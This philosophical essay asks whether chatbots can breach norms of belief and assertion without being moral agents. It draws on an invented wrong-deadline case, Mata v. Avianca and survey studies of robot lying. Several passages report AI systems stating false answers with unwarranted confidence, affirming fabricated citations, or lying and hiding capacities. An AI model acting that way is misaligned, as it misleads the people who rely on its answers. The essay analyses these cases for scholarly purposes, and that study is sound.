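# Can a language model be held to norms of belief and assertion without being a moral agent?

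## The question and an argument that no such norms apply

People criticise chatbots' answers as false, unjustified, overconfident or dishonest, in much the same terms they use for one another. These words appeal to norms of belief and assertion, which are standards for what one may believe and what one may state as true. Philosophers developed such norms for human beings, who can answer for what they think and say. Philosophers of language, epistemologists (who study knowledge and justified belief) and AI researchers disagree about whether the norms apply to a machine that nobody could sensibly blame.

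In an invented case, someone who has lost a lawsuit asks a chatbot for the deadline to file an appeal. The chatbot answers "30 days", with no source or caution. The true deadline is 14 days. When the person repeats the question many times, the chatbot answers "30 days" only 55% of the time and otherwise gives other periods. If the person trusted the first answer and filed on day 20, the appeal would be six days late.

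All four complaints seem to apply. The answer is false, and it had no evident grounds. Its wording is more certain than the repeated trials justify, and if something inside the system marked the answer as unreliable, stating it without qualification looks less than honest. Yet hardly anyone would expect the chatbot to feel guilty. Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, recounts a similar real case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers filed a brief citing nonexistent court decisions that ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, had generated. When the lawyers asked whether the cases were real, the chatbot said they were. In Sarma's view, the system neither malfunctioned nor lied, and the lawyers made the error by treating it as something capable of testimony.

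### How a language model comes to answer

Such a chatbot runs on a language model, a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). A huge set of adjustable numbers, called weights, determines what the function returns. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) use an imaginary credit-scoring program to explain how training sets these weights. The program produces an output from an input, the programmers give that output an error score, and the program changes its weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the score. Over many rounds, the outputs match the examples more closely.

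For a language model, the first examples come from a very large body of human writing, and the error measures how badly the model predicted the token that came next in the text. This stage rewards likely continuations. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, stresses that the training objective encodes regularities in how people use language, not the conditions under which sentences are true. Likely continuations are often true, because people write down many true sentences. In the appeal case, the likely continuation is false, perhaps because most of the deadlines in the training text were for other courts.

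The model is then trained on ratings. In the standard version, which Sarma sets out, people rank alternative answers, a second model learns to predict their rankings and gives each answer a single score, and the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. That one score covers accuracy, politeness, brevity and safety. A model can also do the rating. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, mention "judge" models that grade answers against written criteria, which extends this kind of training to tasks where no program can check the result automatically. If raters like crisp answers and do not know the deadline themselves, they will rate "30 days" highly even if it is wrong. But developers can also reward answers for being correct, so truth may play some part in how these systems are made. Butlin and Viebahn (2025),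 in *AI assertion*, allow that a model trained this way may produce outputs whose function is to describe the world.

The finished model still yields only probabilities. To produce an answer, the surrounding software usually draws one token at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. If "30" has a probability of 0.55 at the point where the number belongs, then about 55 conversations in 100 will contain "30 days". Operators can change the draw by sharpening or flattening the probabilities, excluding unlikely tokens, or always taking the most probable one. With that last setting, the chatbot would answer "30 days" every time, although its weights and probabilities would be unchanged. A user who sees the same answer ten times in a row has therefore learned something about the settings and perhaps very little about the model. Keshet also concludes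 from the random draw that a system whose answers vary is not choosing between them, since it has not weighed 30 against 14 and chosen one.

### Belief, assertion, norm, moral agent

A belief is the attitude we have whenever we take something to be true. It need not involve reflection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the belief that one has a head as an example. The content of a belief is a proposition, which is roughly what a sentence expresses, so the English sentence "the deadline is 30 days" and its French translation can express the same belief. Philosophers disagree about what else belief requires. On representational accounts, a believer has an inner representation of the proposition and uses it in the right ways, for instance in drawing inferences. On dispositional accounts, a believer is ready to act and speak as though the proposition were true. A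 system that gives one answer 55 times in 100 is a difficult case for both kinds of account.

An assertion is the speech act of presenting something as true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* compares "There is beer in the fridge" with a question, a wish and a command about the same beer, and only the first would typically be used to assert anything. But a sentence of that form isn't always an assertion. Williams and Bayne (2024) point out in *Chatting with Bots* that someone who says "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" to test a microphone has asserted nothing, and that a false sentence from a chatbot troubles us less when the user had asked for a short story. The answer to the litigant looks different from both. *The Polite Liar* (2025) discusses a case similar to the litigant's, in which a model with no access to a calendar states "The meeting is at 3 PM." It applies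 the three levels of speech that the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished: the utterance itself, what the speaker does in making it (here, claiming to know), and its effect on the hearer, who relies on the claim. *The Polite Liar* classes the statement as an assertion that lacks the justification assertions call for. Other philosophers deny that a model can assert at all.

A norm here is a standard by which something counts as correct or incorrect, or as what ought or ought not to be. Williams and Bayne list the main candidates for a norm of assertion: one may assert something only if one knows it, only if one believes it, only if one has justification for believing it, or only if it is true. If the chatbot's "30 days" is an assertion, it breaches the truth norm regardless of what went on inside the machine. Whether it breaches the belief norm depends on whether the model has beliefs.

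A moral agent is a being that can be morally responsible for what it does, and so can deserve blame or praise. In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) names four capacities that this requires: action as opposed to mere behaviour, a grasp of moral concepts such as wrongness, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding. Semler notes that toddlers can act but are not yet moral agents, because they lack moral concepts.

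### The argument

From these materials one can build a short argument that criticism of the chatbot, taken at its word, is a mistake.

1. A norm applies to something only if one can properly hold that thing responsible for breaching it.
2. One can properly hold only moral agents responsible.
3. Language models are not moral agents.
4. So no norm of belief or assertion applies to language models.

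The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the first three lines has to accept the fourth. But the premises also support a broader conclusion. They do not mention belief or assertion, so if they are true, no norm of any kind applies to a language model, including norms of grammar, arithmetic and good manners. By the same reasoning, a pocket calculator that returned 5 for 2 + 2 would not violate any norm.

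Still, each premise has some support. Kauppinen, in *Epistemic Norms and Epistemic Accountability*, makes the distinction that premise 1 needs. We can grade an apple by the standards for apples, and a heart can beat well or badly, but neither is accountable for how it turns out. Kauppinen calls such standards "evaluative" and reserves the word "norm" for rules that someone is accountable for following. Keshet similarly says that a thermometer showing the wrong temperature is malfunctioning, and that it would be odd to call it mistaken.

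Premise 2 relies on the idea that holding someone responsible for an act means treating it as something they can answer for, justify or disown. Keshet contrasts a deliberate deceiver with a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. We blame the deceiver, but the seizure is not something the second person did in the relevant sense, so that person has nothing to answer for.

Keshet supports premise 3 by arguing that moral responsibility requires an agent that takes on commitments. To take on a commitment, an agent needs states that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own. Keshet argues that a language model has neither. Its outputs are about appeals or deadlines only because people read them that way, and nothing in the system endorses or disowns them. Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but Keshet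 holds that the same statistical process produces both the reasoning and the answer. Sarma argues for premise 3 from the ratings stage of training. Something governed by a norm treats certain steps as impermissible whatever the gain, but training that reduces every value to one number allows each value to be traded against the rest.

Neither argument is conclusive. Keshet assumes that statistical learning cannot produce states that mean something to the system, and functionalists, who identify mental states by what they do, will reject that assumption. Sarma infers how the trained system works from how the training score is built. That inference is open to doubt, since natural selection also favours a single quantity, reproductive success, and it produced creatures who refuse to do some things whatever they are offered in return.

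### Where the views part company

Those who reject premise 1 hold that a standard can apply to something that cannot answer for what it does. Keshet is among them, despite arguing for premise 3. Keshet holds that any system whose outputs can be evaluated is subject to "thin" normativity, such as the correctness of a prediction, and that only the thicker, moral kind involves accountability. One way to develop this idea is to use the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars's "rules of criticism", which state how a thing ought to be without prescribing any action.

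Some proposals for designing AI systems take the same side on practical grounds. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) calls for explicit and principled norms on how an AI should reason about sources and evidence, and it sets aside as a separate issue whether language models are "really" epistemic agents. Marchal and colleagues want developers to calibrate models to human epistemic norms whether or not the models can form justified beliefs, because safety depends on how the models affect people and other systems. A defender of premise 1 could reply to both that perhaps these norms bind the developers, as a building code binds a builder, and the model is just what they have to get right.

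Premise 2 is open to doubt if some responsibility is not moral responsibility. Kauppinen, whose definition of a norm supports premise 1, thinks there is non-moral responsibility, since the fitting response to a purely epistemic failing is to trust the person less, without blame. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr (2025) gives another reason to doubt the premise. Löhr argues that responsibility for what a chatbot says seems to belong to the chatbot itself, so either chatbots do not really speak or we have to broaden our notion of responsibility.

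Defenders and critics of the argument must both use "responsible" in the same sense in premises 1 and 2. If it means moral responsibility, premise 2 is true by definition, but premise 1 then means that norms apply only to beings that can deserve moral blame, and Kauppinen's apple example does not support that claim. If it means accountability of any sort, including a loss of trust, premise 1 is easier to accept but premise 2 is harder to accept.

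*Black Box Deployed* (2025) mildly challenges premise 3 by offering functional criteria for "artificial moral agents", one of which is that a model's moral outputs stay within the range of what people could defend ethically. But it grants that language models simulate moral behaviour without genuine moral understanding, so a model could meet this criterion and still not deserve blame for anything. Semler makes a stronger challenge in principle, holding that none of the four capacities requires consciousness and that an unconscious machine could therefore one day be a moral agent. Simple chatbots do not qualify, any more than young children or animals do. Premise 3 would then be true of particular systems, but a later system could make it false. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, denies that greater capability could do this, on the grounds that being bound by a commitment means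 having a position among others who can challenge and sanction one, and no test result confers such a position.

Refuting a premise would not be enough to show that the norms of assertion apply to "30 days". The model would also have to assert it, and Butlin and Viebahn, for example, hold that a speaker nobody can sanction makes no assertions. Similarly, the norms of belief would not apply to a model that has no beliefs.

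Some writers accept this conclusion. Sarma compares a courtroom recording with a witness. Both may produce the sentence "The defendant was at the scene", but we can only check the recording for accuracy, while the witness has obligations to keep or break. Sarma thinks a language model is like the recording, and that those who deploy it should manage it as an instrument. Fenoglio likewise holds that human readers alone decide whether an output counts as right, and that only people are accountable for the consequences of using it.

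On this view, evaluating a chatbot is a form of product testing. A tester would ask it the appeal question a thousand times, count the wrong answers, and judge whether that error rate is acceptable for the product's purpose, much as a laboratory checks a thermometer against a reference. The tester could still call an answer "false", meaning that the text is false as readers understand it, but "dishonest" would either no longer apply or be shorthand for a design fault that the company has to fix. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, goes further, holding that a chatbot's outputs are literally meaningless and have meaning only within a kind of make-believe, though people can gain knowledge from them as they do from scientific instruments. The answer "30 days" would then be false only within the make-believe, where the user treats the chatbot as a clerk who knows the court's rules.

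## Grading, criticising, sanctioning and blaming

The argument that no norm applies to a language model depends on the phrase "hold responsible", which covers several quite different things. A litigant who learns that the deadline was 14 days might mark the chatbot's answer wrong, complain that the chatbot had no grounds for it, try to penalise the chatbot, or resent it. In each case, the litigant assumes something different about the chatbot.

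Grading compares a thing with a standard and records the result. It requires only that the thing can meet the standard or miss it.

Criticism here means finding fault with a speaker's reasons. A critic who says "You had no grounds for saying that" assumes that the speaker had some basis for the claim, but a poor one. When criticism takes its full form, the critic also assumes that the speaker can be persuaded by a good objection and would not be persuaded by a bad one.

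A sanction has to be bad for its target, so the target needs something to lose, such as comfort, money or standing. If the sanction is meant to deter, the target must also be able to anticipate it.

Most philosophers think blame involves more than grading, but they disagree about what it adds. Boult reviews several proposals in *There is a Distinctively Epistemic Kind of Blame*. R. J. Wallace thinks blame adds an emotion such as resentment or indignation, Angela Smith a disposition to protest at a wrong, and T. M. Scanlon a change in one's relationship with the person blamed. Only a moral agent can deserve moral blame.

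| Target | Grading | Criticism | Sanction | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer | Yes: it reads three degrees high | No: a reading has causes but no grounds | No: nothing is bad for it | No |
| Dog | Yes: a sniffer dog misses one bag in ten | Only behind its back: it cannot take the point | Yes: it loses a treat | No, though owners scold |
| Child of four | Yes: she skips seven when counting | In simple cases: she can answer "How do you know?" | Yes, if mild | At most partly deserved |
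| Company | Yes: its accounts contain errors | Yes, through the people who speak for it | Yes: a fine or a lost licence | Common in practice, disputed in theory |
| Chatbot | Yes: it gives the wrong deadline | Disputed | Doubtful | Disputed |

The thermometer example shows that we can grade things we can't hold responsible. So anyone who says that norms apply only to things we can hold responsible must, like Kauppinen, mean more by "norm" than a standard for grading.

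Whether the chatbot can take criticism is partly an empirical question. Suppose one user replies "I'm fairly sure it's 45 days", and another pastes in the court's rule, which gives 14. A chatbot that changes its answer for both users is merely agreeable, but one that changes it only for the second does part of what we want from someone who can take criticism. A sceptic could still say that it has no beliefs to criticise.

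Sanctions are harder to make sense of. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) list four ways in which something can be harmful: it causes painful experiences, frustrates a desire, sets back an interest, or lowers the quality of a life. They allow that AI systems may have desires, but see no reason to think blame would generally frustrate those desires, and they doubt that near-future systems will feel anything. Developers speak of "penalties" in training, but these are numbers used to change the model's weights. They correct the system, but no one has shown that they are bad for it. When disappointed users leave, it is the company that loses money. The difficulty of sanctioning a model matters more if, as some philosophers hold, only speakers who can be sanctioned can assert anything.

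### What moral agency requires

A moral agent must respond to moral reasons and have moral understanding. It responds to moral reasons if the fact that an act would hurt someone can count against doing it. Moral understanding takes more than being able to recite norms. Some philosophers also require a moral agent to be conscious or to have interests of its own.

Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, argues that current systems fail a more basic requirement than these conditions, because they cannot act intentionally. Intentional action needs mental states, and Semler tests language models and reinforcement learning systems (which learn by trial and error) against two theories of mental states. Interpretivists say that a thing has beliefs and desires if attributing them is the best way to make sense of its behaviour. Representationalists look for inner states that stand for things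 in the world. Semler finds that existing systems fall short on both theories and show only minimal moral competence. The interpretivist part of that finding could soon be out of date, because the longer the tasks a system completes on its own, the harder it is to explain its behaviour without mentioning goals.

Carissa Véliz reaches the same conclusion with an argument that Semler rejects. In *Moral Zombies* (2021), Véliz argues that nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt pain. On this view, an algorithm that feels nothing may have a ranked list of values, but it does not value anything, so it cannot act for moral reasons. Semler accepts only that a lack of consciousness would bar a machine from some roles in the moral community.

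Véliz's argument is most persuasive for cruelty. It is weaker for norms about evidence, because someone does not have to have suffered to understand that a court's own rule is better evidence than a guess. A machine could therefore fail Véliz's test for moral agency and still be open to criticism of its reasoning.

The philosopher Christian List is more optimistic. On List's account, an agent needs states that represent how things are, states that encode goals, and a capacity to act on the two together. Altehenger and Menges rely on this account and assume that many existing AI systems meet its requirements, which are modest enough that toddlers and many animals meet them too. Moral responsibility requires more, including knowledge and control, but List sees no reason why electronic hardware should rule these out, even if existing systems lack them.

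List compares AI systems with companies, which people hold responsible although a company has no feelings beyond those of its staff. If a company can be responsible without consciousness, it is hard to see why a machine could not be. One reply is that a company gets its understanding from its members. The directors of a ferry line, for example, know what it would be like to drown. A language model has no members, only training text written largely by people who knew such things, and Véliz would say that a model cannot get that knowledge from text.

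List also proposes a kind of responsibility that does not depend on blame. An AI system would be backed by assets or insurance, so that it or its legal representatives could pay compensation for harm. This would help the litigant, but unless the system has some use for money, the payment would sanction only whoever provided the funds.

Semler also distinguishes agents whose acts can be morally wrong from agents who can be morally responsible for their acts. A seven-year-old who steals may be only the first kind of agent. If Semler is right, a being can breach a moral norm without being responsible for the breach, so the first premise of the argument against applying norms to language models fails even in ethics.

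### Blaming what is not blameworthy

Altehenger and Menges argue that there may be some reason to blame a chatbot even if no chatbot is a moral agent. They ask what blame does for us and how much of that it still does when the target is an AI system.

Retribution is not a reason to blame a language model, because it requires harming the guilty, and some doubt its value anyway. Blame can also change behaviour, but only if the system registers the blame and alters its conduct, either because engineers intervene or because it learns from the feedback. An angry message may change the rest of a conversation with a chatbot, but it affects later conversations only if the developer or a memory feature carries it over.

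Blame's other functions depend less on its target. It starts conversations about what was wrong, registers protest, and signals which norms the blamer stands by. People still condemn slaveholders and Nazis who died long ago. Altehenger and Menges think pedestrians could also condemn a self-driving car that puts its passengers' speed above pedestrians' safety, whether or not the car could understand the condemnation.

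Blame also helps people manage relationships. Altehenger and Menges imagine an AI system that replaces a butler and starts neglecting the staff plan to hunt for bargains online. The household stops relying on it and orders a replacement, much as an employer would take the task away from a careless butler. They compare this with a regulator who revokes a ferry company's licence and with an owner who spends less time with a pet that bites.

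The comparison with the dead does not prove as much as Altehenger and Menges need. Slaveholders were moral agents when they acted, so the example shows only that we can blame someone who can no longer listen, not something that was never answerable. The household's response to the failed butler also looks a lot like replacing a dishwasher. Altehenger and Menges could answer that the program, unlike a dishwasher, has priorities, but their argument would then depend on the claim that these systems are agents in List's sense.

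Altehenger and Menges accept that blame is fully appropriate only when its target is blameworthy. The usual objection to blaming the blameless is that it hurts someone who does not deserve it, and they point out that this objection does not apply if blame cannot hurt an AI system. But Piovarchy notes in *Scepticism About Epistemic Blame Scepticism* that philosophers typically call blame fitting when it correctly represents its target as culpable, so blaming a chatbot that is not culpable would misrepresent it, even if the blame did no harm. It could also draw attention away from a designer who is at fault. Altehenger and Menges grant that worry and claim only that the benefits of blame give us a reason to blame AI systems, which other reasons may outweigh.

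### Epistemic blame

Moral blame seems too harsh a response to many bad beliefs. If a colleague believes a story about Prince Harry's love life because a tabloid printed it, resenting them would be absurd, but you might trust their word less next time. Boult argues that a response like this can be a distinctively epistemic kind of blame.

Boult's account extends Scanlon's account of blame. Members of a community depend on one another for information, such as bus times. Each expects the others to be reliable and intends to trust them unless there is good reason not to. Boult calls this the general epistemic relationship. A dogmatic or wishful thinker falls short of it. To blame such a person epistemically is to judge that they have fallen short and to change one's intentions and expectations towards them as a result. People can also fall short as listeners. Boult borrows a case from Miranda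 Fricker in which a man dismisses a woman's word out of prejudice, and argues that the woman may blame him epistemically as well as morally.

None of this requires anger, which helps explain why epistemic criticism is usually unemotional. A drawback is that very mild reactions count as blame. If a shopper notices a cashier reasoning carelessly and trusts the cashier a little less as a result, Boult accepts that the shopper has blamed the cashier.

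Matheson and Milam (2022), whose case Piovarchy sets out, think that non-moral blame is never justified. In their view, people are blameworthy only for failing to meet an obligation, and all obligations are moral. They observe that football fans challenged for blaming a player who missed the goal tend to fall back on moral points, such as the player's huge salary or lack of practice. They add that the urge to blame someone for shoddy reasoning fades when we imagine that nothing important is at stake.

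Piovarchy replies that the fan was blaming the player for missing, and that a player who apologises is also apologising for the miss. A moral consideration can be present without being the reason for the blame. Against the second point, Piovarchy imagines philosophers who believe that all justified blame is non-moral. They could demand examples of wrongdoing with every trace of bad reasoning or ugliness removed, and then report that they no longer felt like blaming anyone. This reply shows that Matheson and Milam's method favours whoever sets the test, but it does not establish any epistemic obligations. To establish those, Piovarchy argues that communities depend on reliable informants and so have reason to uphold epistemic norms.

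Smartt (2024), another sceptic whom Piovarchy answers, thinks epistemic blame is redundant because calling someone's belief irrational already warns others not to rely on them and presses them to improve. Piovarchy responds that we can sensibly say someone is too irrational to rely on and add that we do not blame them, so evaluation and blame must differ. That seems right, but it is awkward for Boult too, because the speaker in the example has withdrawn trust without blaming. Boult can say that withdrawing trust counts as blame only when it responds to a judgement that the person has damaged the relationship, though the behaviour may be the same in both cases.

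On Boult's account, epistemic blame could in principle apply to something that moral blame cannot, because it requires neither ill will nor voluntary control over beliefs. A being that cared about evidence but had no moral concepts might be open to it. It is less clear whether current chatbots are, because the relationship Boult describes holds between epistemic agents, who are capable of concern for whether their attitudes and actions are justified. Boult contrasts the confidence we have in such agents with the way a compulsive gambler relies on a sports team to win. The litigant may have relied on the chatbot in the gambler's way all along. If so, the litigant's later loss of trust is only a revised estimate of the chatbot's reliability, rather than blame.

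According to Altehenger and Menges, Scanlon sets a looser condition, on which anything able to make decisions and to conform regularly and nonaccidentally to a relationship's standards can be a party to it. A chatbot trained for accuracy might qualify, if choosing an answer counts as a decision. Piovarchy's own theory fits chatbots less well. It treats blame as an outside pressure that works partly by being unpleasant and gradually leads people to internalise norms. Training on ratings also begins as outside pressure and ends by changing a model's dispositions, but there is no evidence that unpleasantness plays any part in it.

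### How people judge lying machines

Ordinary speakers are less hesitant than philosophers. Kneer (2021, *Can a Robot Lie?*) recruited 399 people online and analysed responses from the 333 who met the study's criteria. Each read one version of a story in which Ken, a hotel receptionist, thinks the manager is in her office and does not want to be disturbed, and tells a guest that she is not in the hotel. Ken was either an experienced employee or an advanced robot "which can take its own decision". In half the versions the manager was in the hotel, so the statement was false. In the others she had left without Ken's knowledge, so it was true by accident.

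When the statement was false, 92% said that the human had lied, and 92% said that the robot had. When it was accidentally true, the figures were 75% for the human and 64% for the robot, a difference that was not statistically significant. Participants also rated how much blame Ken deserved on a scale from 1 to 7. They blamed Ken more when the statement was false, but their ratings did not differ significantly between the human and the robot.

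Kneer concludes that, in this context, people apply the concept of lying to robots just as they do to humans. But participants read in the story what Ken thought, so they did not have to decide whether a robot can think that a manager is in her office. They only had to decide what to call it when a robot thinks so and says the opposite. In the litigant's case, nobody has told him or her that the chatbot "thought" the deadline was 14 days, and most of the dispute is about whether it thought anything at all.

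Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, asked participants directly about mental states. They recruited 614 people and analysed 513 responses. In their story, Jarvis manages a farm's potato fields and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. Each participant read one of twelve versions, which varied whether Jarvis was a person, a company or a robot, whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and whether many people fell ill or heavy rain prevented any harm.

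The type of agent made no significant difference to how wrong participants thought the action was. It had a small effect on blame (partial eta squared, a standard measure of effect size, was 0.038), while whether Jarvis knew of the danger had a large one (0.219). Participants blamed the company about as much as the person. They blamed the robot less when people fell ill than when nobody did, which Stuart and Kneer call the "inverse outcome effect". Stuart and Kneer suggest that people want a human to answer for real harm and so play down the robot's part. The effect is fragile, since it only just reached significance when the robot knew of the danger (p = 0.047) and fell short of it when the robot did not (p = 0.078).

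Stuart and Kneer also tested whether people meant "knew" literally. Participants rated their agreement with four statements: that Jarvis knew, that Jarvis "knew" in quotation marks, that Jarvis had information, and that Jarvis was aware. Ratings followed much the same pattern for the robot, the company and the person, and Stuart and Kneer infer that people were not speaking metaphorically about the robot. However, participants did not have to choose between the statements. They also accepted the version in quotation marks about as readily for the person as for the robot, so many of them may not have read the marks as a sign of metaphor.

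The earlier findings that Stuart and Kneer review are mixed. In experiments by Malle and colleagues, roughly 60 to 70% of participants were comfortable blaming artificial agents for moral violations. Yet when Banks asked people directly whether a particular robot had a mind, about 60% said no. People may use mental terms to explain what a robot does but withdraw them when asked about its mind.

Newer findings are less uniform. *Robot Deception*, a Neuroscience News article, describes an experiment in which 498 people each read about one of three kinds of robot deception. They disapproved more of robots that hid a capacity they had than of robots that lied about the outside world or feigned a capacity they lacked. In *Robots that lie*, Gillham (2024) reports that participants in the same research usually blamed third parties such as developers for the deceptions they found unacceptable. Kneer's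 participants could not blame a developer, because the story did not mention one and the only blame question was about Ken.

*Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* reports a survey of 220 people and 12 interviews about deceptive output from ChatGPT. The kinds respondents encountered most often were oversimplified and outdated information. But the researchers counted any false, inaccurate or misleading information as deceptive, so these answers do not show that users think ChatGPT intends to deceive them.

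People's views of these systems also shift easily. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 470 people to watch one of three short videos about language models or no video. Presenting the models as companions changed which mental capacities people attributed to them. Since a short video can change these attributions without any change in the models, the attributions are poor evidence of what the models are like.

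People's judgements about robots are good evidence of what words mean. If nearly everyone calls a robot receptionist a liar, the ordinary meaning of "lie" probably covers more than human beings. But these judgements cannot settle whether a robot deserves blame, because a majority can be wrong about who deserves blame, as majorities were when courts put animals on trial.

How much people's expectations of chatbots reveal about norms of belief and assertion depends on where those norms come from. If a norm of assertion follows from the nature of assertion itself, a survey of hotel guests would not change it. If communities uphold such norms because they need reliable informants, as Piovarchy suggests for epistemic norms, then what people expect of chatbots is part of the evidence. People may not expect the same of chatbots as of one another. HERA's *NIHAI*, the page of a European research project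 that Kneer leads, summarises a 2025 study by Kneer and Viehoff that set fairness against the greatest total benefit. People favoured fairness more often when an AI system made the decision than when a human did. The project is still studying the norms of assertion that people apply to chatbots and to humans.

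## How an "ought" can apply to something that has no control

We cannot believe things at will, yet it seems true that we ought to believe some things. You ought to believe, for instance, that you are reading this sentence. *Ought to Believe* (Chrisman 2008) introduces this puzzle about people, which closely resembles the one about chatbots, by contrasting belief with action. If someone offered you a million pounds to raise your hand, you could easily do it. But if the offer were for believing that the United States is still a British colony, you could say that you believed it, or book a hypnotist, but you could not simply believe it.

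Doxastic involuntarism is the view that we cannot form beliefs just by deciding to ("doxastic" means "to do with belief"). It still allows for indirect control, since people can change their beliefs roughly as they change their blood pressure, by doing other things with foreseeable effects. Richard Feldman points out that this is sometimes very quick. In his example, you are offered a reward for believing that your office lights are on, so you switch them on. But this only works for beliefs that you have the power to make true.

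William Alston used involuntarism to attack the idea that we have duties about what to believe. His argument is short:

1. A person ought to believe something only if believing it is under the person's voluntary control.
2. Beliefs are never under our voluntary control.
3. So it is never true that a person ought to believe something.

The first premise applies to belief the principle that "ought" implies "can". The epistemologist Perrine notes that Alston took this principle from a broadly voluntarist conception of responsibility. The argument that no norms apply to language models has the same form as Alston's. Both conclude that a norm does not apply to a subject because the subject lacks something (control in Alston's argument, moral agency in the other). Anyone who wants norms of belief to bind people but not language models has a reason to worry about Alston's argument, because if it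 is right, those norms do not bind people either.

According to lecture notes from UC Davis, Alston went on to defend an account on which a belief can be good, relative to the aim of believing truths and avoiding falsehoods, without fulfilling any obligation. Beliefs would then be good or bad in something like the way eyesight is. An optician can find your eyesight poor without supposing that you control it. Alston's critics mostly want to keep the "ought" as well.

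### Replies to Alston

Some critics argue that we do control our beliefs. Sharon Ryan says that once she has a reason to change her mind, she can and does. Chrisman replies with a distinction he takes from Pamela Hieronymi. A constitutive reason for a belief bears on whether the belief is true, and anyone who finds such reasons convincing already has the belief. An extrinsic reason bears on whether the belief would be a good one to have. A court's published rule is a constitutive reason to believe that the deadline is 14 days, while a bribe to believe it is an extrinsic one. We weigh extrinsic reasons when we choose what to do, but our beliefs do not respond to them. So Ryan can follow the evidence, but that does not mean she can choose what to believe.

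Matthias Steup thinks choice of that kind is the wrong test. Saying that someone could have chosen not to believe that cats are mammals might mean that they would not have believed it if they'd had a reason not to, which is true of most of us. It might instead mean that they would not have believed it if they had intended not to. That is false, but Steup sees no reason to judge the freedom of beliefs by a standard that suits actions. On his view, a walk in the park is free if the walker takes it for practical reasons, without being coerced or manipulated, and a belief is free if the believer holds it for reasons that bear on its truth, and not because of wishful thinking, prejudice or hypnosis.

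Chrisman grants that beliefs can be free in this sense, but thinks Steup has confused freedom with voluntary control. A belief can be free of irrational influence even if the believer couldn't produce it for a reward, and Alston said "ought" requires that sort of control. This seems right as a reading of Alston. Steup can still ask why "ought" should require so much control, and Chrisman also thinks it often doesn't.

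By Steup's test, a chatbot that changes its answer only when a user pastes in the court's rule is responding to the right sort of reason, while one that changes its answer just to agree with the user is more like a person engaged in wishful thinking. But the test is for beliefs, so a chatbot that has no beliefs could not pass it, however well it behaved.

Two other replies to Alston dispute the link between "ought" and "can". Feldman compares "ought to believe" with the oughts that come with a role. Teachers ought to explain things clearly, even if they are too incompetent to do so. Feldman says we are all in the role of believers, and anyone in that role ought to follow the evidence. Chrisman objects that the oughts of belief apply to us whatever roles we have or want. Feldman could answer that we cannot opt out of being believers, but having no choice about a role does not give its standards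 authority. For example, a kleptomaniac may have no choice about being a thief, but it isn't true that they ought to steal.

Hilary Kornblith hopes to explain this authority by appealing to human ideals. Believing in accordance with the evidence is part of an acceptable ideal. Someone could also perform the role of a slave well, but no acceptable ideal includes being a slave, so nobody ought to be a good one. Because we use ideals to guide action, they have to take some account of what people can do, but particular people can fall short of them without choosing to. For example, a kleptomaniac ought not to steal, even if they cannot help it.

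Chrisman agrees that the oughts of belief come from ideals. But the incompetent teacher and the kleptomaniac fail at things other people do at will, whereas nobody believes at will. Even an ideal thinker could not collect the million pounds. An example in which one person lacks control therefore cannot explain an "ought" that applies where everyone lacks it.

Feldman's idea may suit chatbots better than it suits people. A chatbot's role is optional, because a company chose to offer it as a source of answers and could have offered it as a writer of short stories. That role alone seems enough to explain why the chatbot ought to give the right deadline.

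### The clock that ought to strike on the quarter hour

Chrisman's own solution starts from oughts that concern the state of things rather than actions. A doctor tells a patient, "You ought to have lower blood pressure." A clock repairer says that a clock's chimes ought to strike on the quarter hour, and the head of a summer camp says that all the beds ought to be made every morning. Such oughts can be true of things that never do anything, such as a bed, which has no control over whether it is made.

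Chrisman takes the distinction from Wilfrid Sellars, who called an "ought to be" of this kind a rule of criticism and an "ought to do" a rule of action. A rule of action applies only to an agent who has the concepts needed to follow it. For example, "pick up your friend at six" applies only to someone who understands times and promises. But a rule of criticism applies whether or not its subject could understand it.

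Logicians often blur this difference by rewriting every "ought" in the form "It ought to be the case that...". A driver's duty to collect a friend on time then looks just like the rule about the clock, although only the driver is required to do something. Chrisman also sets aside two uses of "ought" that don't state rules of either kind. "It ought to rain tomorrow" is a prediction, and "the party ought to start early" may mean only that an early start would be desirable. A user who says of a chatbot, "It ought to know this one, the rules are all over the internet," may likewise just be predicting that it will get the answer right.

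Sellars developed the distinction to explain how rules govern language. One of his rules, as Chrisman adapts it, is that people ought to respond to red objects in sunlight by saying "this is red", or being disposed to say it, when suitably prompted. A toddler learning the word cannot follow this as an instruction, because following it would require the concept of red, which the toddler is still acquiring. But the rule applies to the toddler as a rule of criticism, and parents use it when they correct the toddler.

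Chrisman treats "ought to believe" in the same way. "You ought to believe that the earth is round" states how you ought to be. It can be true even though you can't believe things at will, just as you ought to feel outrage about genocide even though you can't feel outrage at will. In Chrisman's view, small children and even some animals ought to believe certain things, although they have no concept of judgement and could not follow a rule about what to judge.

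Applying this to the chatbot takes another step, because Chrisman writes about belief and the chatbot produced a sentence. People control what they say, so the usual norms of assertion look like rules of action. If I may assert only what I know, I can comply by keeping quiet. A model may not be able to follow instructions in that sense, so the rule would have to concern its dispositions, as Sellars's rule about "red" does: the model ought to be such that it does not answer "30 days" when someone asks about a 14-day deadline. A disposition comes in degrees, unlike the striking of a clock at a given moment. A model that gives the wrong answer 55 times in 100 falls far short of the standard, and one that gives it once in a thousand falls slightly short.

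### From "ought to be" to "ought to do"

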